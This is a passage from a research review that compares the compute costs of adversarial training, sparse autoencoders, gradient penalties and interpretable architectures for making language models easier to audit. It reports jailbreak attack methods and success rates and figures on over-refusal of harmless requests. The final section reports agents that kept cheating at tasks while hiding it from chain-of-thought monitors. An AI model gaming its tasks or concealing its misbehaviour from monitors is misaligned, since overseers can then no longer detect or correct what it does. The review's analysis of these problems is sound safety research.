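Here L is the loss on an example and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, and τ is 1, the last gets 71% of the weight instead of 25%. Reweighting takes very little extra compute because the losses are already available. The program can learn the strength of the reweighting gradually or recompute it at each step.

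The table shows some of the results. The attack success rate is an average over direct requests, human-written attacks and two automated attacks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last column shows the score on 40 simple, harmless requests.

| Model | Adversarial training | Attack success rate | MMLU | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | none | 85.6% | 59.1% | 100% |
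| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 7.5% | 57.1% | 90% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 58.2% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | CAPO with WARDEN (computed) | 12.1% | 56.5% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT | 1.3% | 57.5% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | MixAT with WARDEN (learned) | 0% | 57.4% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 5.0% | 64.9% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT | 6.3% | 64.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | CAT with WARDEN (learned) | 0% | 63.6% | 65% |
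| Llama 3 8B | CAT with WARDEN (computed) | 4.5% | 64.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT | 3.1% | 63.5% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | MixAT with WARDEN (learned) | 1.3% | 63.5% | 100% |

General knowledge scores fell by less than three points in every case. The larger drawback was over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests. Adding WARDEN to CAPO nearly halved the attack success rate on Zephyr, but the model then failed on more than half of the harmless requests. Over-refusal isn't inevitable, since MixAT with WARDEN did best for Zephyr on both attacks and harmless requests, but it is hard to predict. For example, a publicly released version of Llama 3 trained with CAT scored 85% on the harmless requests, while the version that Zhang and colleagues trained with the public code scored 100%. The test has only 40 harmless requests, so each one counts for 2.5 points.

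Over-refusal could hinder auditors as well as users. In *AuditBench*, the most helpful tools prompted the model in many different ways, and an auditor would probably uncover less with these tools if the model often refused harmless questions.

Zhang and colleagues did not test interpretability, and these methods may not improve it. The attacks cover a narrow set of harmful requests, and the rest of the loss is meant to preserve the model's other behaviour. If it succeeds, training might also leave most of the internal features unchanged. The small change in MMLU score is consistent with that, but it can't show whether the features changed.

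The evidence is mixed even for refusal. Abbas and colleagues found that embedding-space training made Llama 2's representation of refusal slightly less compact. Elimadi's more encouraging results also came from training with embedding-space attacks, but that training used a billion tokens of general text and a next-token prediction loss. Elimadi knew of no earlier study comparing the SAE features and circuits of ordinary and adversarially trained language models.

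### Attacking activations and training fewer weights

Latent adversarial training attacks the model's activations at a layer inside the network instead of the vectors at its input. These attacks are meant to trigger harmful behaviour even when nobody knows which prompt would do so. Casper, who had argued that adversarial training could serve as an interpretability tool, helped develop the method. Abbas and colleagues found that it made the representation of refusal more compact. That makes it the most promising of these methods for an auditor, although the result covers only one behaviour in one model.

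Attacking an internal layer saves some compute because the attack's backward pass can stop at that layer. The saving is small if the layer is near the input. In principle, the program could also store the activations just before the attack and skip the earlier layers on each forward pass. An attack halfway through the network would then need about half as much compute per step.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on language models adapted to classify text. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B judging whether film reviews were positive. The attack success rate is for GCG, the attack that searches for real tokens.

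| Adversarial training | Compute per example (trillion operations) | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97% | 98% |
| Attacks on real tokens | 3,750 | 58% | 100% |
| Embedding-space (CAT) | 185 | 8% | 98% |
| Latent | 167 | 2% | 95% |
| Low-rank, with attacks on a smaller model | 140 | 15% | 98% |

Training on real tokens took about 20 times as much compute as CAT and produced a less robust model, though more training rounds might have helped. Latent training appears to need less compute than CAT, but it used eight attack steps to CAT's ten. By the researchers' formula, CAT would have needed about 154 trillion operations with eight steps.

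A model that resists attacks on its activations doesn't always resist attacks that use real text. In a task with very short prompts, GCG still succeeded 88% of the time against a smaller model with latent adversarial training, compared with 4% against one adversarially trained on real tokens.

The method in the last row, which He and colleagues developed, saves compute in two ways. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small component, inserted at one layer, that corrects the activations there. In Llama, this component has 0.0066% as many parameters as the whole model. The method also runs the attack on a smaller copy of the model:

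1. Score each neuron in the model's feed-forward blocks by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to it, and add up the sizes of these products over a sample of text.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring 25% of these neurons to make the smaller copy.
3. Run the eight-step attack on the copy.
4. Apply the resulting perturbation to the full model, and update the small component.

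The choice of neurons matters. On the smallest of the three models tested, removing 25% of neurons by this score cut the compute per step by about a fifth and raised GCG's success rate from 26% to 33%. Removing 25% at random instead raised the success rate to 95%, and removing 50% by the score raised it to 89%.

Together, the two changes used 29.6% less compute than latent training on average. The saving was 16% for Llama, the largest model, and 41% for a three-billion-parameter model. This difference can't be attributed to size alone, because the researchers attacked the smaller model halfway through its layers and Llama much nearer the input. Measured training time fell by 32% on one model and 13% on another. Memory use fell more, by 57% and 74%, so the method's main practical benefit may be that training fits on fewer chips.

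An auditor is unlikely to gain much from adversarial training that inserts a component at one layer and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The layers before the component compute what they did in the original model, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would find the same features there. The later layers may receive different inputs, but their weights are the same. If ordinary training has left the model full of overlapping features, a small correction at one layer can't reorganise them. The researchers used ideas from circuit research to make training cheaper, but did not compare the models' circuits before and after training.

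CAT also updates only a small set of added weights, though these are spread across the network. This saves little compute because the attack still has to run through the whole model. By the counting rule used earlier, updating every weight would raise the compute for a ten-step run from 24 units to 26. A developer who wants to change the model's representations broadly might as well train all of the weights, as Elimadi did, if there is enough memory.

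### Fewer attack steps on general text

The most plausible saving for an auditor is to keep Elimadi's type of training but use fewer attack steps. For the further training stage on 1% of Grok 4's token count, cutting the steps from ten to two would reduce the estimated extra cost from $42 million to about $16 million. Three steps would cost about $20 million. One step would cost $13 million, but saving about $3 million more than with two steps is hardly worth the added risk of catastrophic overfitting.

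Elimadi's results suggest that a weaker attack might be enough. One copy of GPT-2 Small trained with half the largest perturbation budget needed as few connections as the most robust copy at 90% and 95% faithfulness. It also lost only about half as much of its score on the Greater-Than task. A one- or two-step attack should be more accurate within a smaller budget, so a developer who halved the budget might also need fewer steps.

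The two copies that failed the check for robustness to stronger attacks also had smaller circuits than the ordinary model. Each needed 2,000 connections to reach either 90% or 95% faithfulness, while the ordinary model needed 4,000 and 16,000. So a model may not have to be fully robust for an auditor to benefit. But those copies had trained against ten-step attacks and only narrowly failed the check. The gap between their losses under one-step and ten-step attacks was at most 0.15 nats, compared with 23.5 nats for the collapsed one-step model.

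Testing this directly would take little compute. A researcher could repeat Elimadi's training with one, two and three attack steps and compare the features and circuits with those of the ten-step copies. Even a ten-step copy of GPT-2 Small would take about three hours to train on a single H100 at the efficiency of Grok 4's training run. Small models use chips less efficiently than that, so training would take longer, and the SAEs and circuit searches would add more time.

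## Does robustness get cheaper as models grow?

On the evidence so far, making larger models robust takes more total compute, but it may take a smaller share of the compute a developer already uses for training. Larger language models need fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of robustness, but each example takes so much more compute that the total still rises. Image classifiers become more robust with scale, but slowly, and their robustness seems to be approaching a limit. Nobody appears to have measured whether larger models also gain more interpretability from adversarial training.

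### A scaling law for robust image classifiers

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues, who counted 27 forward passes' worth of compute in each of their adversarial training steps, fitted such a law for CIFAR-10. They trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images. The basic form of their law is

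$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

L is a loss that combines performance on clean and attacked test images, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The first term is the loss from having too small a network, the second is the loss from having too little data, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. If α were 0.3, for example, doubling the number of parameters would shrink the first term by about a fifth and leave the other two unchanged.

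The quality of the artificial images also matters, so in the full version of the law, B and E depend on it. The fitted floor on the loss was 0.56 with one of the better image generators, and it would be 0.48 with perfect images.

The law also gives the best way to divide a compute budget. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a developer can use extra compute to train a larger network or to train on more images. With good images, the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.48, and the best number of images as compute to the power 0.52. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore train a network about 3.0 times as large on about 3.3 times as many images. Nearly the same rule applies to ordinary language models. With the worst images, a simpler version of the fit implied that most of the extra compute should go to a larger network.

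Earlier record-holders for robustness used networks that were too large and trained them on too little data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the previous record's compute budget to train a 79-million-parameter network that was about one point more robust than the old 267-million-parameter one. They also calculated that a network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss. An auditor might welcome that trade because a smaller network has fewer parts to inspect, although each part may do more jobs.

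With a larger budget, robust accuracy reached a record 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. Robust accuracy here means accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the usual limit of 8 brightness steps of change per pixel.

### Why the forecast stops near 90%

According to the scaling law, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited compute. People score about 90% on the same attacked images, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching them would take roughly 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, for a network that sorts tiny pictures into ten classes. The estimate extrapolates up to a billionfold beyond their largest run, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but even a hundredth of that compute would be far out of proportion to the task.

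The ceiling exists partly because some attacked images no longer match their labels. An attack may turn a blurry horse into something that most people would not call a horse, and a classifier that agrees with them is marked wrong. To see how common this is, three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four classified it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence, which left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, the attacked image looked like a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. The rest did not clearly look like any class.

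Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for about six of the roughly ten points between human performance and a perfect score, but the gap between the network and people stays at about 17 points.

The human figures are rough. They come from only three people, and the researchers assumed that these people would have correctly classified all 7,371 images that the network got right. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, and people might do worse against attacks designed for them.

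Invalid images are partly good news for an auditor, because if a change that fools the network also fools people, the two are probably relying on similar parts of the picture. But Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training also create invalid images. The network then learns, for instance, to label a convincing picture of a ship as a horse, which is unlikely to make it easier to interpret. A smaller perturbation budget would reduce this problem.

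### Have newer networks beaten these figures?

An earlier attempt at a scaling law was even more discouraging. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 CIFAR-10 classifiers and found that the best robust accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only about 61.4%. Their best network reached 60.14%. They also repeated a published recipe that was supposed to give 63.58% and got 59.92%, which suggests that small training details matter a good deal.

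Bartoldson and colleagues easily exceeded those figures a year later. They used up to 300 million artificial images, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million, so a shortage of data probably explains much of the flat curve. Debenedetti and colleagues had already noticed that networks with extra data gained more from additional compute.

At least two networks have since beaten the 73.71% record, though neither comes close to 90%. The highest figure among the networks that Bunzel surveyed is 75.28%, which was reached without extra scale. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) took a network that was already robust, froze its weights and added a filter before each activation function. The filter replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average. If a channel averages 2.0 and the threshold is 0.1, the filter turns 1.95 into 2.0 and leaves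 2.3 alone. Small changes around the average carry little information about the label, but an attacker can use them.

This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% with almost no extra compute and almost no change in clean accuracy. Amini and colleagues conclude that fragile features survive adversarial training in weakened form, so an auditor can't assume that even a highly robust network is free of them.

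The other result comes from a different type of network. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers, which process an image as a series of small patches. They varied both the size of the network and the length of training:

| Network | Training length (epochs) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
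|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Smaller | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The larger network trained a little under a third as fast as the smaller one, so the runs in the second and third rows took about the same computing time. Training the smaller network for longer helped slightly more than enlarging it. The run in the last row took about 16 times as long as the one in the first, and its robust accuracy was 3.7 points higher.

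Clean accuracy rose as well, so a developer can recover some of the performance lost to adversarial training by using more compute. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers still score higher, at 99.5%. Better methods may recover more of the loss. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes improving clean and robust accuracy together by having the classifier learn from an image generator's internal representations.

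### Do large models become robust on their own?

If models became more robust as they grew, frontier developers might get some of the benefit without adversarial training. The results in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) initially seem encouraging. Across 36 vision models, the attack success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. A tenfold increase in training data lowered it by only 3.2 points, and by less than half a point once the researchers accounted for larger models tending to have more data.

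But these "attacks" are not the kind used in adversarial training. The figure is an average over six categories, including colour shifts, geometric masks laid over the picture, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. None of them uses the model's gradients to find its weak points. The models in the size comparison had received supervised, contrastive or self-supervised training, not adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues leave gradient attacks to future work, so their trend doesn't show how the cost of adversarial training changes with size.

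Results for language models are less consistent. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) made classifiers from Pythia models (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion to 14 billion), and attacked these with GCG, which searches for a short string of tokens to add to the prompt. When the task was to judge whether a film review was positive, GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam detection, however, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

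Other studies find exceptions. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters generally resisted attacks better than versions with 1 billion and 8 billion. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) compares 21 language models and links greater capacity to greater robustness. But its attack consists of putting wrongly labelled examples in the prompt, and even then a 3-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 7-billion-parameter one.

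A larger model can also take more compute to attack without being much safer. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute it takes to get chat models to comply with harmful requests. The table compares two sizes of Qwen2.5, neither of which had adversarial training in this study. Compute is averaged per request at the point where half of the attacks have succeeded.

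| Attack | Compute, 0.5B model (trillion operations) | Compute, 7B model (trillion operations) | Success within ten steps, 0.5B | Success within ten steps, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 | 400 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting by another AI model | 16 | 39 | 99% | 97% |
| Ready-made templates | 8 | 23 | 99% | 94% |

GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the larger model and failed more often. Most of the increase comes from running a model about 15 times as large. The other two attacks worked nearly as well as they did on the smaller model, and an attacker can choose whichever needs the least compute. Size alone is therefore not a good reason to skip adversarial training, whether the aim is security or easier auditing.

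### Fewer examples but more compute

Howe and colleagues also trained their classifiers adversarially, and this is the most direct evidence on how the cost changes with the size of a language model. In each round, they did the following:

1. Attack some of the training examples with GCG, using the current model, and add 200 attacked examples to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 examples from the pool and from the clean training data.
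3. Train the model on them, then start the next round.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but used more compute overall. A model ten times as large as another uses ten times as much compute per example, so it would have to need only a tenth as many examples to break even. The larger models' savings in examples were too small to offset their higher compute per example.

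When larger models started out more robust, they kept their lead during training but did not extend it, so their advantage doesn't seem to come from learning faster.

Frontier developers may care more about the compute for adversarial training as a percentage of pre-training compute, and by that measure the result looks better. Pre-training used about 300 billion tokens for every Pythia model, so pre-training compute grew roughly in line with model size. The compute for each attacked example also grew roughly in line with model size. A given percentage of pre-training compute therefore covers about the same number of examples at every size, and a model that needs fewer examples needs a smaller percentage. Frontier developers usually train larger models on more text as well, which would reduce the percentage further.

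Adversarial training can take a tiny percentage of pre-training compute. Before adversarial training, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pre-training compute succeeded about 50% of the time on the spam task. After adversarial training with 0.001% of pre-training compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For Pythia, 0.001% is the compute needed to pre-train on 3 million tokens. The lowest Grok 4 estimate, about $4,900, uses this 0.001% share.

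The training also did little harm to accuracy on clean examples, which usually stayed the same or improved. But each model was a classifier for a single task, and most of the tasks were easy. Howe and colleagues did not test whether a model trained to resist attacks on spam detection became worse at anything else.

Robustness also became more predictable. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* shows attack success changing smoothly with the amount of compute the attacker or defender uses. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar result for models that match search queries to documents, whose robustness followed a smooth scaling law in both model size and data size after adversarial training. If that holds more widely, a developer could use small models to forecast the cost of making a large one robust before training it.

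Attacks that take little compute may be less useful for training larger models. When Howe and colleagues trained models on random strings of tokens and then tested them with GCG, the attack's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, but larger models gained less. They suspect that simple defences are enough to improve a very weak model, while a model that already resists most attacks has to learn something more sophisticated. The experiment did not involve embedding-space attacks, so it doesn't rule out saving compute by using fewer gradient steps. But a shortcut that works on GPT-2 Small would still need testing on larger models.

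### Attackers against defenders

More adversarial training makes a model harder to attack, but an attacker can respond by using more compute. Howe and colleagues plotted the compute used for adversarial training against the compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. Both axes were logarithmic, so the slope of the line shows how fast one must grow, in percentage terms, to keep up with the other. If the slope is 1, an attacker has to double their compute to maintain that success rate whenever the developer doubles the training compute.

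The slope was below 1 at every model size studied. If it were 0.5, for example, a developer who did four times as much adversarial training would only double the effort an attacker needs. For a model of fixed size, then, extra adversarial training raises the developer's effort proportionally more than the attacker's.

The line also moved up and to the left for larger models, which means that a successful attack took more compute relative to the training. Howe and colleagues raise the possibility that, if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it, but their evidence comes from classifiers with at most 11.6 billion parameters. The comparison also doesn't account for the fact that a developer does the training once, whereas an attacker using GCG has to spend compute again on each new input.

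After training against strings added at the end of a prompt, the larger models also resisted strings inserted nine tenths of the way through, and did so better than small models. But no model, large or small, reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

This race matters little to a developer who only wants a model that is easier to audit. The finding that larger models needed fewer examples in these experiments is more relevant. For a model that cost as much as Grok 4, a further stage of adversarial training on general text might cost about $230 million if the amount of text has to grow with the model, but well under $1 million if a billion tokens are enough at any size. The finding suggests the lower figure is more likely, but it concerns how much training makes a model robust, and making one easier to interpret could take a different amount.

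### Does the gain in interpretability grow too?

None of the studies described so far compares the interpretability of adversarially trained language models of different sizes. Elimadi compared features and circuits only in GPT-2 Small. Abbas and colleagues used a much larger model but measured only its representation of refusal, so comparing the two studies can't show how interpretability changes with model size.

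The gain in interpretability may change with model size, but the reasons to expect this point in different directions. Image classifiers with spare capacity tended to gain features under adversarial training, so a larger model might give an auditor more to interpret. But if larger models become robust after fewer examples, their internals may also start to change after less training.

Ordinary scaling does little to make models easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared nine vision networks and found little or no difference in interpretability, even though their ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85%. Some of the newest networks did worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest. Any gain in interpretability would therefore have to come from the training method.

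*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) measured interpretability across sizes for models with a built-in module that represents human-understandable concepts. Over a thousandfold range of compute, all four of its interpretability measures improved with scale, and the module made only a small, fixed change to the rate at which performance improved. Results from the small models predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model to within 0.11 nats. These models were not adversarially trained, and the measures may not suit models without such a module. But a similar study of adversarial training would answer the question directly.

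The Pythia models would be good candidates because they share an architecture and a pre-training dataset and differ mainly in size. Repeating Elimadi's ten-step training on a billion tokens with the 12-billion-parameter version would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. At the efficiency and price of Grok 4's training run, this would take about 290 hours on one H100 and cost less than $600. The SAEs and circuit searches would add to the cost, and a real run would be less efficient, but a university laboratory could easily afford the training itself.

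Researchers would have to look at the absolute number of connections in a circuit as well as the proportional reduction. Most components in a language model can connect to every later one, so the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. A model with ten times as many components as GPT-2 Small would have about 3.2 million connections instead of 32,491. Suppose adversarial training helped this model as much as it helped GPT-2 Small, so that a circuit with 95% faithfulness needed an eighth as many connections. If circuits also took up the same share of both models, an auditor would have to read 200,000 connections instead of 1.6 million, which is still far too many for a person.

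## What do other ways of making a model easier to audit cost?

Instead of training a model adversarially, a developer could use tools that leave it unchanged, penalise its gradients, change its architecture or keep its written reasoning readable. These methods need anywhere from a tiny fraction of the original training compute to a thousand times as much. Researchers have tried only the ones that need little compute on very large models.

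### Interpreting the model as it is

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't affect the model or its ordinary performance, so the developer pays only for compute. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have extracted as many as 34 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

By a rough calculation, training a dictionary of that size for a model like Grok 4 would cost about $40,000 for one layer and $4 million for a hundred. This assumes that 10,000 numbers represent each token at the chosen layer. For each feature, the SAE then needs 10,000 weights to detect it and another 10,000 to write it back, which comes to 680 billion weights in total. At 6 operations per weight per token, training on 10 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² operations, which I priced at the cost per operation of Grok 4's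 training run.

The layer size and the amount of text are guesses, and the developer would also have to store about 200 terabytes of activations per layer or generate them while the SAE trains. Even so, SAEs for every layer would probably cost much less than the $42 million estimated for a further stage of adversarial training on 1% of the token count. An auditor who wanted features from the adversarially trained model would still need SAEs, so the $42 million would be in addition to their cost.

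The main drawback of an SAE is that its reconstruction leaves out some of the information in the model's activations. To measure this loss, an auditor can replace the activations with the reconstructed ones and see how much worse the model's predictions become. A larger dictionary usually makes the drop smaller but takes more compute.

Even a perfect reconstruction would not prove that the model uses the features the SAE found. Mack and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on language models with random weights. Although these models had learned nothing, their features scored nearly as well on automated interpretability tests as those from trained models. So a high score may partly reflect patterns in the text or the design of the SAE.

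Circuits built from SAE features can also be huge. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that one such method needs thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. A newer method gives cleaner circuits in production models, but an analyst must trace them separately for each prompt, and the circuits don't fully explain what the attention heads attend to. In *AuditBench*, adding an SAE made little difference to an AI auditor's success on average.

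### Penalising the gradient

A developer can also train a network directly to have more readable saliency maps. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, did this by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \right\rVert_2^2$$

The second term is the sum of the squared gradients for all pixels, and λ sets its weight. A network with a low penalty doesn't change its answer much when any pixel changes slightly.

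The program has to compute the input gradient and then differentiate that computation. By the counting rule used for attacks, the forward pass and the backward pass to the input take 2 units of compute, and differentiating both takes another 4. These 6 units are twice the compute of an ordinary training step, whereas adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes 7.7 times as much as an ordinary step.

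Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on small classifiers of digits, letters and house numbers. They chose the penalty weight that made the network most resistant to attacks designed for other networks, as long as the network kept at least 97% of its accuracy on ordinary images. Accuracy usually changed little. The saliency maps became easier to read as reasons for the predictions. Images altered to make the network mistake one digit for another often looked like the other digit, and people in a small study tended to find the network's mistakes reasonable. But the networks were still vulnerable to attacks that used their own gradients.

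In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) tested whether making networks more interpretable also makes them more robust. They trained networks to match readable saliency maps and found that this did make them more robust. The maps came from another network that had already been through adversarial training, so a developer would have to train both networks. For auditing, it would be simpler to inspect the adversarially trained network.

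Adversarial training can itself act as a gradient penalty. If each pixel may change by at most ε and the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the attack raises the loss by

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \sum_i \delta_i g_i = \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

where g is the gradient. Unlike the squared penalty, this one keeps pushing on small gradients. Reducing a gradient from 0.1 to 0 lowers the sum of sizes by 0.1 but the sum of squares by only 0.01. Training therefore tends to remove faint speckles from the map altogether.

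Gong, Dou and Farnia, in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, used this relation to design attacks that produce particular kinds of map. One version, the elastic net, combines both penalties. They trained classifiers on ten ImageNet classes, mostly with a one-step attack. By the counting rule, this takes about 1.7 times the compute of an ordinary step. The table shows some of their results. The pixel-removal score measures how much better the map's top pixels predict the label than its bottom pixels.

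| Training | Sparsity of the map | Pixel-removal score | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.5% | 1.81% | 89.0% |
| Limit on each pixel, ε = 0.01 | 56.7% | 2.95% | 90.5% |
| Limit on each pixel, ε = 0.05 | 62.0% | 2.12% | 84.1% |
| Limit on each pixel, ε = 0.10 | 65.5% | 1.97% | 78.9% |
| Elastic net, best setting | 57.4% | 3.24% | 87.7% |

The smallest budget improved the map without reducing accuracy. Larger budgets made the map sparser but less informative, and the largest reduced accuracy by ten points. A developer who chose the cleanest-looking map would have picked the worst of the three.

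The researchers also added the penalty directly to the loss, without an attack, and the maps stayed unstructured. So the attack may justify its compute even when robustness isn't a goal. But all of these experiments used image classifiers, and even a clean map doesn't show how the model produces its output.

### Changing the architecture

Other researchers have tried to make the mechanism itself simpler. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models with a different activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), which multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax over the layer:

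$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

With inputs of 6, 1 and 1, the outputs are about 5.9, 0.01 and 0.01, so the strong neuron's value barely changes. With three inputs of 3, each output is only 1. This discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons. The extra arithmetic is tiny compared with the matrix multiplications, but the strongest neuron may still have more than one meaning.

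Gao and colleagues at OpenAI went much further by making nearly all of a model's weights zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and kept fewer as training went on, until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, so an auditor has much less to trace.

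They trained small models on Python code and looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks. At a similar training loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary one. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, and the circuit for it had nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation has opened, another registers which mark opened it, and an attention head copies that information to the end.

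The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, and one led to a useful prediction. The model computes how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause the mistake, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is stronger evidence of understanding than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers used the circuit to find a failure they had not seen before.

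Such a model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. If that held for a model like Grok 4, training would cost $49 billion to $490 billion. Adversarial training, by contrast, doesn't increase the compute needed to run a model of a given size.

Much of the compute goes into multiplying by zero. Skipping the zeros is difficult because chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks but only about 60 trillion on anything else. Computing the weight gradients still involves multiplying two dense matrices. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they doubt such models will ever match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They rule out training an interpretable frontier model this way.

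With the number of nonzero weights fixed, larger models were both more capable and more interpretable. But the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still describes this as a challenge. Later progress has been in analysing small models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

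A developer might be able to release an ordinary model and use a sparse one only to interpret it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text, and translated that change back, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggest building such a copy only for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, which would save compute. So far they have tried the method only on four-layer models.

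Mack and colleagues propose an architecture that needs fewer resources, the ParityTransformer. It works like an ordinary language model with a sparse dictionary built in before each feed-forward block. The block receives only the features the dictionary selects, so it can't use anything the dictionary leaves out. A simple rule calculates each feature's direction from its number, which saves memory because the program doesn't have to store the dictionary.

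The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained by Mack and colleagues needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the same loss as an ordinary model trained on 3 billion, and each token took 1.22 times as long, so training took about 8 times as long overall. For a 205-million-parameter model, the same calculation gives about 14 times. Mack and colleagues call this increase an "interpretability tax" and put it at 8 to 14 times for the larger model, though the upper figure seems to fit only the smaller one. The tax may fall as models get larger, but two models are too few to tell.

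In compute alone, this is close to the 8.7x multiplier for ten-step adversarial training throughout pre-training. The benefits were mixed. On three standard tasks, including the names task and Greater-Than, researchers could change the model's answer by editing fewer features than with an SAE on an ordinary model. The features also scored slightly higher on sparse probing (0.802, against 0.786 and 0.769 for two kinds of SAE), but lower when an AI model had to explain them (0.796, against 0.859 and 0.891). The dictionary also leaves the attention heads as hard to interpret as before.

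### Keeping written reasoning readable

Many frontier models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought before they answer, and another AI model can monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. Reading the chain of thought requires no extra training, but training can make it less informative.

OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, published in March 2025, describes training agents with a reward that included a monitor's verdict on their reasoning. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, they kept cheating at their tasks but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. The researchers concluded that developers may have to avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought. They introduced the term "monitorability tax" for the improvement developers give up by avoiding it. That improvement varies between models, so no single percentage applies to all of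 them.

Google has measured the harm from putting training pressure on a model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small experimental run with this pressure. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. If cheating itself rose by as much, the amount of unmentioned cheating roughly quadrupled.

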